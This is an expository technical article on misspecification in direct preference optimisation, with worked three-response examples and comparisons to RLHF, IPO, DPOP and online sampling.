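# Misspecification and parameterisation limits in direct preference optimisation

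## How direct preference optimisation works and what it assumes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities to agree as closely as possible with a large collection of these choices. Developers usually apply DPO to a model that has already learned to write from a large corpus and to follow instructions from examples. Comparisons are useful at this stage because a rater can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the ideal one.

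In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They derived it from the RLHF objective, so under their assumptions the two methods have the same solution. One of those assumptions is that the model can represent any distribution over responses, which no practical language model can do. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed that without this assumption DPO can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons from exactly the process the theory assumes.

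### Preferences, rewards and two-stage RLHF

Let x stand for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model produces y when given x. The function π is the model's policy. The usual theory connects policies to raters' choices through a reward r*(x, y), a single number for how good a response is. Nobody observes this number directly. What raters supply is choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of choices:

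P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability one half. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability about 0.73, and with a gap of 3, about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, using the model does not mean claiming that human values are literally scalar or logistic. The model is useful because it gives a likelihood, a formula for how probable the observed choices are under a given reward.

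Two-stage RLHF uses that likelihood first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In the reward-modelling stage, developers train a separate network r_φ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. The network is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. In the policy stage, they train the language model to maximise

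E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the policy being trained, with parameters θ, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The expectation is over prompts and over responses sampled from π_θ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over these responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises departure from the reference.

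The penalty is needed because the reward network was trained on responses like those the reference produces, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can drift towards text whose high scores don't reflect its quality. The policy stage also takes the most compute, because the model has to generate fresh responses throughout training, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The results are sensitive to several settings.

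### The derivation

DPO removes the policy stage by solving it on paper. Suppose that some reward r is given, and consider a single prompt x. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the penalised objective and collecting terms gives, for any policy π,

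E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The remaining divergence cannot be negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy reweighted towards high-reward responses. It approaches the reference as β grows, and as β shrinks towards zero it concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce.

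This formula had been known for some time and was of little direct use, since computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Every reward is thus a log-ratio of its own optimal policy to the reference, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards at the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels:

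r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

Nothing intractable is left. The last move is to put the trainable policy π_θ where the optimal policy stood and fit it to the raters' choices by the same likelihood as before. The quantity

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

is the implicit reward of the policy, and the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)) over the data. This is the reward-modelling loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network. Each training step pushes to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, and pushes harder when the implicit reward currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss depends only on that gap. The probability of the chosen response can therefore fall during training, as earlier studies that Gopalan and colleagues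 cite found, so long as that of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

Suppose there are two responses and β = 1. The reference gives each response probability 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The implicit rewards are then log 1.6 and log 0.4 (natural logarithms, about 0.47 and −0.92). Their difference is log 4, about 1.39, and σ(log 4) = 0.8, so the policy corresponds to a prediction that raters will choose the first response 80% of the time. Conversely, the optimal policy for rewards of log 4 and 0 is exactly (0.8, 0.2). Each of these rewards exceeds the corresponding implicit reward by log 2.5, which is the β log Z(x) term that cancels when the rewards are subtracted.

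With the same two policies and β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward difference falls to about 0.14 and the predicted preference to about 0.53. To predict 0.8 at this β, the policy would need odds of 4¹⁰ to 1 in favour of the first response, or about a million to one. A smaller β therefore requires the policy to move further from the reference to predict the same preference. The prediction depends on this movement, not on the policy alone. If the reference were also (0.8, 0.2), a policy of (0.8, 0.2) would have an implicit reward difference of zero and a predicted preference of one half.

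### The step that needs a tabular policy

The identity with the two divergences holds for every policy, but the optimum is π_r only if π_r is among the available policies. In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues take the maximum over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning all distributions. Such a class is commonly called tabular, because it can be pictured as a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for each prompt and response.

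The same condition appears in the theorem that *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* offers as DPO's justification. If the reference gives every response a positive probability and β is positive, then every reward, up to a constant for each prompt, equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The paper concludes that "we do not lose any generality in our reward model". The theorem is correct, but it allows π to be any distribution over responses, while training searches only the policies that some setting of θ can produce, which are called the model's policy class. When this class excludes some distributions, the theorem does not guarantee that it contains the policy matching a given reward.

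A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, has a policy class of this smaller, parametric sort. Gopalan and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of class by comparing d, the number of parameters, with m, the number of prompt–response pairs. In a tabular class d equals m, but for language models d is far smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a single prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token responses, while a very large model has perhaps 10¹² parameters. Changing one parameter also alters the probabilities of a great many responses at once, so training cannot set them one by one.

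The number of parameters does not settle how much this matters for a given model. DPO needs the class to include only one particular policy, the one that is optimal for the true reward, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats its presence as the key assumption behind the method. A class of dimension d misses almost every reward in a space of dimension m, but human preferences are not a random point in that space, and a large network may come close to them. DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to six billion parameters. When the language model GPT-4 compared summaries of forum posts with human-written ones, it favoured those from DPO about 61% of the time and those from RLHF with PPO about 57%. DPO can therefore still work in practice when the assumption fails, but the guarantee no longer holds.

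### Realisable and misspecified targets

In statistics, a target is realisable if the model class contains it, and otherwise the model is misspecified for it. In DPO, the target is the true reward r*, and the model class is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how those responses compare, so r* counts as realisable if it matches some implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt.

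DPO is fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) examines how this method behaves when no parameters are right. It shows that, under regularity conditions, the estimate still "converges to a well defined limit" as data accumulate, though that limit may or may not be right for the quantities a researcher cares about. The usual significance tests are no longer valid, so the paper supplies replacements, along with tests for detecting misspecification. White credited Berk and Huber with raising the question of convergence earlier.

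Let g be the true distribution of the data and f_θ the model's. Informally, with enough data, the average log-likelihood approaches the expectation of log f_θ under g. Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows that this expectation equals a constant minus KL(g ‖ f_θ), so maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence from the truth to the model. In *The Sandwich Estimator*, Geyer (2003) calls the limit of the maximum likelihood estimate "only the best approximation to the truth possible within the assumed model".

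For DPO, the data are raters' choices, and "best" has a specific meaning. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO with unlimited data selects, from the implicit rewards available, the one that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) KL(P*(y beats y′ | x) ‖ P_r(y beats y′ | x)).

P* is the true preference probability, P_r is the probability predicted by the candidate reward r, and the pair count n(x, y, y′) is how often the data compare responses y and y′ to prompt x. If r* is realisable, every term can be zero at once, and the counts make no difference as long as the comparisons cover the responses well enough to determine the reward. If r* is not realisable, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the counts determine which pairs are fitted better.

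Suppose a policy has a single parameter p, the probability of giving a cautious response rather than a blunt one at each of two prompts. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = 1, the predicted preference for caution is p. Raters choose the cautious response 80% of the time at one prompt and 20% of the time at the other. A tabular policy could fit both rates exactly, but the one-parameter policy cannot, and its DPO loss is lowest when p equals the average preference for caution, weighted by the number of comparisons at each prompt. The best-fitting p therefore depends on the mix of comparisons, even when raters' preferences at each prompt stay the same. It is 0.5 with equal counts, 0.74 if 900 of every 1,000 comparisons come from the prompt where raters prefer caution, and 0.26 if those proportions are reversed.

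Closeness in this sense concerns predicted choices, so White's result does not imply that the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons also has a high expected reward. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a case with three responses in which that policy has a lower expected reward than the reference policy.

### Three limits on the models, and too little data

"Misspecification" can refer to several different faults in preference training, and remedies for one may do nothing for another.

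In the case just described, the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy for r*. This also affects two-stage RLHF, whose final policy must come from the class too. But RLHF can learn the reward with a separate network and then search the class for the policy that does best on the penalised objective. DPO has no separate reward model, so the limits of the policy class also limit the rewards it can learn. Gopalan and colleagues call the result "reward misspecification", which is accurate because the implicit reward does not match r*, but the cause is the policy class.

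The reward model class can also be too small to contain r*. This problem affects only two-stage RLHF, which trains a separate reward network. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO can recover it from unlimited data, while RLHF may miss it because its learned reward is distorted.

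Finally, the preferences may not follow any Bradley–Terry model. Then there is no r* for any model to match, and larger networks cannot help. Circular preferences are the obvious case, and a measure called triangle-curl quantifies departures of this kind among three responses. Preferences can also violate the model while ranking the responses consistently. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the reward gaps are log 4 each, and the model requires that they choose A over C about 94% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no assignment of rewards fits all three preferences. Detecting the problem takes at least three responses, because with only two, some reward gap fits any preference rate other than 0% or 100%.

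Unlike these problems, a shortage of data can be fixed by collecting more. In the example with cautious and blunt responses, 900 comparisons at one prompt and 100 at the other would give an estimate of p with a standard error of about 0.013 around 0.74. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the error to about 0.0013, but the estimate would still converge to 0.74, while the raters' actual preferences are 0.8 and 0.2. Shi and colleagues separate the two effects by first analysing both methods with infinite data and perfect optimisation, where any remaining gap must come from the model classes, and then considering finite samples. In practice the two are harder to separate. A network with billions of parameters can fit a modest set of training pairs almost perfectly, so a low training loss is not evidence that its policy class contains the right policy for prompts and responses outside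 that set.

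## A three-response example in which DPO lowers the reward

The policy at the end of the previous section had only one parameter, so it had to compromise between two prompts. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a three-response example in which a similar compromise makes the policy worse than the reference it started from. This happens even though the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the comparisons are unlimited, and the optimiser finds the true minimum of the DPO loss.

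### DPO as a weighted projection

The example depends on how DPO chooses among the rewards that its policy class can express. As the previous section stated, it picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by its count. This is the first proposition of Gopalan and colleagues, and its proof is short. For a single pair, let p be the true probability that y wins and q the probability that the implicit reward predicts. The expected loss on one comparison is

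−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p),

where KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the raters are, and training cannot change it. Multiplying by the pair counts and adding up shows that the DPO loss equals the weighted sum of divergences plus a constant, so the same policy minimises both.

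Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward r* onto the surface formed by the rewards that the policy class can express. It selects the point on that surface nearest to r*, where the distance depends on the pair counts.

Gopalan and colleagues call this divergence "reverse KL", which can be misleading. In their formula the true probability comes first and the prediction second, so the average runs over the raters' actual choices. But *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "reverse" for KL(π ‖ π_ref), because the distribution being optimised comes first. By that convention DPO's projection uses the forward divergence, as maximum likelihood always does. The direction affects which compromise minimises the divergence. When raters disagree on a pair, KL(p ‖ q) grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so it heavily penalises near-certain predictions.

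A similar theorem holds when the raters do not follow a Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training projects the preference probabilities in the data, whatever they are, onto the set of probabilities that scores can produce, again in KL divergence. In that setting no scores can match the raters, whereas in the three-response example matching scores exist but the policy class cannot express them.

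### The rewards within reach of the reference policy

For a large network the surface of expressible rewards has no simple description, but close to the reference policy it is nearly flat. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the reference. A small change in the parameters changes each log-probability roughly in proportion, so

r̂_θ(x, y) ≈ β ∇log π_θ₀(y|x) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇log π_θ₀(y|x) lists how fast the log-probability of y responds to each of the d parameters.

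A reward function can be written as a list of m numbers, one for each prompt–response pair. Each of the d parameters also gives a list of m numbers, which are the responses' sensitivities to that parameter. The reachable rewards are the sums of multiples of these d lists. They form a flat set of at most d dimensions in m-dimensional space, like a line or plane through the origin in ordinary space. The origin corresponds to the reference policy, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere. Changing β changes how far the parameters must move to reach a given point in the set, but doesn't change which points are in it.

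The approximation improves as β grows. The reward differences that DPO has to fit don't depend on β, so with a larger β the parameters can fit them by moving less, by an amount of order 1/β. The leading error is proportional to β times the square of that movement, so it is also of order 1/β. Gopalan and colleagues therefore state their local results for sufficiently large β. Rafailov and colleagues' default β of 0.1 is small, so the flat approximation is only a guide there. The three-response example does not need the approximation, because its set of expressible rewards is exactly a line if we ignore constants.

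### Three responses and one parameter

A single prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 1. The trainable policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so the reference is the policy with θ = 0. Raising θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The probability of y₃ always lies between the other two.

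Relative to the reference policy, the three log-probabilities change by θ, −θ and 0, minus a shared constant. The implicit reward is therefore (u, −u, 0) up to a constant, where u = βθ. The true reward (1, 2, 0) does not have this form. It puts both y₁ and y₂ above y₃, whereas (u, −u, 0) puts one of them above y₃ and the other equally far below, so no policy in the class orders all three responses correctly.

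Each of the three pairs would be easy to fit alone, but each requires a different u. The last two columns give the fitted policy's predictions for two sets of pair counts.

| Comparison | True probability that the first wins | u that fits this pair exactly | Prediction with counts 5, 5, 50 | Prediction with equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ against y₂ | 0.27 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| y₂ against y₃ | 0.88 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
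| y₁ against y₃ | 0.73 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

To find the compromise, set the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to u to zero:

2n₁₂[σ(2u) − σ(−1)] − n₂₃[σ(−u) − σ(2)] + n₁₃[σ(u) − σ(1)] = 0.

Each bracket is the predicted probability minus the true probability for one pair. The factor in front multiplies the pair count by the rate at which that pair's reward gap changes with u, which is 2, −1 or 1. The left side increases with u, so the equation has exactly one solution.

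Gopalan and colleagues took n₁₂ = 5, n₂₃ = 5 and n₁₃ = 50. The equation uses exact probabilities, so multiplying every count by the same factor would not change the solution, which is u ≈ 0.40. With β = 1, which reproduces their figures, this gives θ ≈ 0.40 and a policy of (0.47, 0.21, 0.32). The average reward falls from 1 to 0.895, and the best response is now the least likely of the three.

With ten comparisons of each pair, the solution moves to θ ≈ −0.43. The policy becomes (0.21, 0.48, 0.31), and the average reward rises to 1.17. This change comes only from how often each pair is compared, since the raters' preferences and the responses are the same as before. Even this better policy gives y₃ more probability than y₁, although raters choose y₁ over y₃ 73% of the time.

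A little algebra shows where the harm begins. The average reward is

(e^θ + 2e^−θ)/(1 + e^θ + e^−θ),

which is below 1 exactly when θ is positive. The solution for u is positive when the left side of the equation is negative at u = 0, and that happens when

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

If the data contain five comparisons of each of the other two pairs, 19 comparisons of y₁ with y₃ are enough to make DPO lower the reward. The published example uses 50, which makes the effect larger. At β = 1, changing only the counts can move the average reward anywhere between about 0.85, when nearly all comparisons are of y₁ with y₃, and 1.75, when nearly all are of y₂ with y₃.

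The inequality does not depend on β, so changing the penalty's strength cannot prevent the failure, but it does change the form the failure takes. At β = 10, θ is only 0.04 and the average reward is 0.987. At β = 0.1, θ is 4.0 and the policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.98, so the average reward is again close to 1, but the probability of the best response has fallen from one third to about 0.0003.

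### Why exact RLHF cannot lower the average reward

Two-stage RLHF is limited to the same one-parameter class. Suppose its reward model has learned r* exactly, and let π̂ be the policy in the class with the highest penalised reward. The reference is also in the class and pays no penalty, so

E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_ref[r*] + β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r*].

The guarantee requires an accurate reward model and an optimiser that finds the maximum, and practical RLHF has neither. It does not require a large policy class. In the example with β = 1, the penalised objective peaks near θ = −1.0, where the average reward is about 1.42, compared with 1.58 for a tabular policy. The small class therefore reduces the reward RLHF achieves, but not below that of the reference policy. The guarantee also does not depend on the pair counts, provided there are enough comparisons to learn r*, because the policy stage averages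 over the policy's own responses rather than over the pairs that raters saw.

### IPO and DPOP on the same comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues also ran two variants of DPO on the example.

| Method | Pair counts (n₁₂, n₂₃, n₁₃) | θ | Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.895 |
| IPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 0.969 |
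| DPOP | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 0.969 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| IPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.10 | (0.30, 0.37, 0.33) | 1.03 |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses a different weakness. When raters almost always agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses widens, so training can override the penalty for leaving the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this as the stated reason for IPO. The remedy is a squared error with a fixed target. In the form that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) sets out, the loss for one comparison is

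(log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the part of β. Averaged over many comparisons in which y wins with probability p, the best gap between the two log-ratios is (p − ½)/τ. For y₁ against y₃ with τ = 1, that target is 0.23, whereas DPO with β = 1 aims for a gap of 1.

IPO loses less reward here because its target is smaller. At θ = 0 the derivatives of the two losses have the same sign for any set of counts, so both methods move θ in the same direction, and IPO starts to lower the reward at exactly the same threshold as DPO. With equal counts, the smaller target limits the improvement, and IPO gains 0.03 in reward while DPO gains 0.17.

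DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the reward gap whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write the quantity inside the logistic function as

r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) − λ max(0, −r̂_θ(x, y_w)),

with λ setting the size of the penalty. In the three-response example every response wins some comparisons, so a move in either direction incurs a penalty. Working through this formula with β = λ = 1 and n₁₂ = n₂₃ = n shows that the policy stays exactly at the reference while n₁₃ is between about 1.2n and 7.1n. Above that range it moves the wrong way, as it does in the published case, where n₁₃ is 10n. DPOP thus tolerates more imbalance than DPO or IPO, but over much of the range it does so by learning nothing.

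AuxDPO, the authors' own method, reached θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 with both sets of counts.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

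In their simplest experiments, they trained three models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average across ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

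Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's internal representations. The more similar the representations of the two responses in a pair, the more an update that lowers one response's probability tends to lower the other's. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals. Cho and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π_θ(y_l|x), so it becomes very large as that probability shrinks, and the loss can approach its minimum whatever happens to the chosen response.

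The failure in the three-response example differs from displacement. In displacement, both probabilities fall but the gap between them still widens in the direction raters want, whereas in the example the better response becomes less likely and the worse one more likely, so the gap between y₁ and y₂ moves the wrong way. Displacement can also occur with a single comparison, so it does not require a conflict between pairs. Razin and colleagues analyse the path that gradient training takes, while Gopalan and colleagues analyse the exact minimum of the loss, which any successful optimiser would reach.

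Across the whole dataset, the example does not meet the definition of displacement above. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, y₁ wins most of the comparisons and its probability rises, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses increases by about 0.15. A developer who monitored that average would see no sign that the average reward was falling.

### Coverage

DPO can also fail because its comparisons leave out some of the responses a policy might give. Song and colleagues studied this using a condition called global coverage, which requires a constant C such that π(y|x) ≤ C π_ref(y|x) for every policy π in the class and every prompt x and response y. Here π_ref represents the data, assuming that raters compare responses sampled from it.

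They show what can go wrong without this condition in another three-response example. The reference policy never produces the third response, so the comparisons contain no information about it. A policy can therefore have an implicit reward that is nearly right on the first two responses and still give the third some probability. Its divergence from the reference is then infinite, and its penalised reward is minus infinity. Two-stage RLHF with a bounded reward model avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. Gopalan and colleagues object that, although such a policy exists, it is unclear whether DPO would ever return it.

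Poor coverage cannot explain the earlier example. A uniform reference over three responses satisfies the global coverage condition with C = 3, since no probability exceeds 1. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. This is consistent with the sufficiency theorem of Song and colleagues, which has a second condition on ε, the mean squared error of the implicit reward under the reference. Ignoring constants, the theorem bounds DPO's shortfall in penalised reward by C√ε.

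In the example, ε cannot be small, because even the best u, −0.5, leaves an error of 0.5. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, DPO selects a u with an error of 1.04, which is worse than the 0.67 from predicting that all three responses are equally good. Both papers are therefore right. Coverage is enough only when the policy class can also express something close to the true reward, and more data will not help if it can't.

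The link between responses that causes the failure here can also help DPO generalise. In a simulation with 100 responses, Song and colleagues described each response by 16 features and made both the true reward and the policy's log-probabilities linear in those features (up to normalisation), so the reward was realisable. They supplied comparisons among only the first 50 responses. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response overall, which was not in the data. In another simulation, they gave every response its own parameter and left half of the 500 responses out of the data. This tabular class removes misspecification, but it gave DPO no way to generalise from the responses in the data, so probability moved to the unseen responses whether they were good or bad.

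### What the example implies for large models

This example refutes the claim that DPO matches RLHF for every policy class when the data are unlimited and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its single parameter, three responses and lopsided counts may limit what we can infer about a network with billions of parameters, but they don't make it less valid as a counterexample. It is also stronger than an earlier example by Shi and colleagues, in which DPO merely leaves the policy where it started.

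Many preference datasets have counts far more lopsided than the threshold ratio of about 3.6 to 1, because they compare each response with just one other and never with the rest. This weakens the objection that the example relies on lopsided counts. DPO can also lower the average reward when the counts are equal. Suppose the reference has θ = 2 instead of 0, so that its probabilities are about (0.87, 0.02, 0.12). The equation for u is unchanged, except that u is now β(θ − 2). With equal counts and β = 1, DPO moves θ to 1.57, which reduces the probability of y₁ and raises that of y₂, as one would hope. But y₃ starts out more than seven times as likely as y₂ and gains most of the probability that y₁ loses, so the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

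The objection about size is harder to answer. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that even a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters cannot express every reward function, but DPO needs the model to express only one, at least approximately. The harm in the example also requires comparisons that the policy cannot satisfy together. A network that fits nearly all its training pairs faces little such conflict on them, but experiments are needed to determine whether it faces conflict on other prompts.

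DPO's misbehaviour in large models is not conclusive evidence of a limited policy class, because other causes can produce similar symptoms. The lost refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct are one example, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) provides another. It measured the gap between the log-probabilities that a reference model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses before training. This gap had a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs, while the correction required by the rewards averaged 0.20. The paper concludes that DPO pursues a fundamentally different objective from RLHF for nearly half of the pairs. When the reference favours the rejected response, DPO can improve on the reference and still leave the policy favouring that response. DPO's scores on a chat benchmark fell when the researchers deliberately corrupted the reference. This fault lies in the reference, so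 a larger policy class would not remove it.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in the three-response example. They kept the prompts, responses and raters' preferences fixed, varied only how often each pair appeared, and checked whether the trained model's average reward changed even with plentiful data. They did not run this test in their experiments on language models, where they varied the training method and the number of trainable parameters instead.

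## RLHF and DPO compared when either model is too limited

The three-response example favoured RLHF by giving it a perfect reward model and limiting only the policy. In practice either model can be too limited, and Shi and colleagues worked out what happens in each combination. They score a policy by its value V, the true expected reward minus the KL penalty. A reward model is adequate if its class contains r* (up to a constant for each prompt), and a policy is adequate if its class contains π*, the policy with the highest possible value. The results in the table assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

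| Reward model | Policy | Higher value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal | Both methods find π* |
| Adequate | Limited | RLHF, or a tie | RLHF maximises V over the class, while DPO fits preferences |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO, or a tie | DPO finds π*, while RLHF optimises a distorted reward |
| Limited | Limited | Either (equal if the two classes match) | The outcome depends on the errors in the two learned rewards |

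The middle two rows follow almost directly from the definitions, except for the claim that one method can be strictly worse. Shi and colleagues prove that claim with two small examples.

### The same constraint in the policy and in the reward model

In both examples, a prompt has three responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The true reward is r for y₁ and y₂ and 0 for y₃. Each response has a feature vector, and the vector for y₃ is the midpoint of the other two.

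Shi and colleagues limit the policy by making it log-linear. The log of each response's probability relative to the reference is then a weighted sum of the response's features, up to a normalising constant. Because the features of y₃ lie midway between those of y₁ and y₂, the policy can raise y₁ relative to y₃ only by lowering y₂ relative to y₃ by the same factor. The probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, which is the same policy class as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues.

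The pairs come from the reference policy, so all are equally common. Comparisons of y₁ with y₃ push θ up, and comparisons of y₂ with y₃ push it down equally hard. Raters split evenly between y₁ and y₂, which pulls θ towards zero. DPO therefore returns the reference policy for any values of r and β.

RLHF can do better, because moving θ in either direction takes probability away from y₃. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, its best policy has θ near 10 or −10 and puts more than 99.9% of the probability on one of the two good responses. Its value is about 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the reference. A tabular policy would reach 0.96 by splitting the probability between y₁ and y₂. RLHF does better than the reference only if the penalty is weak enough. Expanding V around θ = 0 shows that the reference is a local maximum once β exceeds r/3, and a numerical check indicates that it is then the best policy in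 the class, so both methods return it.

Shi and colleagues also limit the reward model instead, making the reward a weighted sum of the same features and leaving the policy tabular. This forces the reward of y₃ to be the average of the other two. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference policy, with a value of 0.67 at the same r and β. The constraint does not apply to DPO, which reaches 0.96.

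The earlier *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) found a related advantage for DPO. It studied linear rewards and log-linear policies, and judged policies by their expected reward without the penalty. If the best linear reward is off by at most ε on any response, the paper's upper bound on RLHF's shortfall includes a term 2ε, which more data cannot reduce. The bound for DPO can instead have a term proportional to β, which shrinks if developers lower β as the data grow. But this result assumes that the policy class contains the optimal penalised policy, so lowering β does not fix a limited policy, as the three-response example showed.

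### What fresh comparisons can and cannot fix

Online DPO samples new responses from the current policy during training and collects new comparisons of them, so the pair counts change as the policy changes. These counts determine which pairs a limited policy fits best, which is a reason to think better sampling might repair DPO.

Shi and colleagues tested this idea with a sampler called PILAF. It draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it, one shifted further from the reference and one shifted back towards it. They proved that with this sampler, a gradient step on the DPO loss is approximately a step towards higher V. The approximation error grows with the range of the rewards and with the mismatch between implicit and true reward gaps. Training can remove this mismatch unless the policy is too limited.

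They reused the limited-policy example with r = 12 and β = 1, and restricted θ to between −2 and 2. The policies at the ends of this range have a value of about 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference policy. Online DPO with PILAF still returns the reference policy, as ordinary DPO does.

This happens because each pair contributes to the gradient of V in proportion to the difference between its true and implicit reward gaps, whereas its contribution to the gradient of the DPO loss depends on the difference between two probabilities, which is never more than 1. Suppose that θ has become slightly positive, so that y₁ is more likely than y₂. Pairs of y₁ and y₃ are then more common than pairs of y₂ and y₃, which favours raising θ further. With reward gaps of 12, this imbalance outweighs the pull of the y₁–y₂ pairs back towards equality, and V keeps rising. The large gaps have much less effect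 in the DPO loss. PILAF gives extra weight to pairs whose predicted preferences are near 0 or 1, but this is not enough to compensate, and θ falls back to zero.

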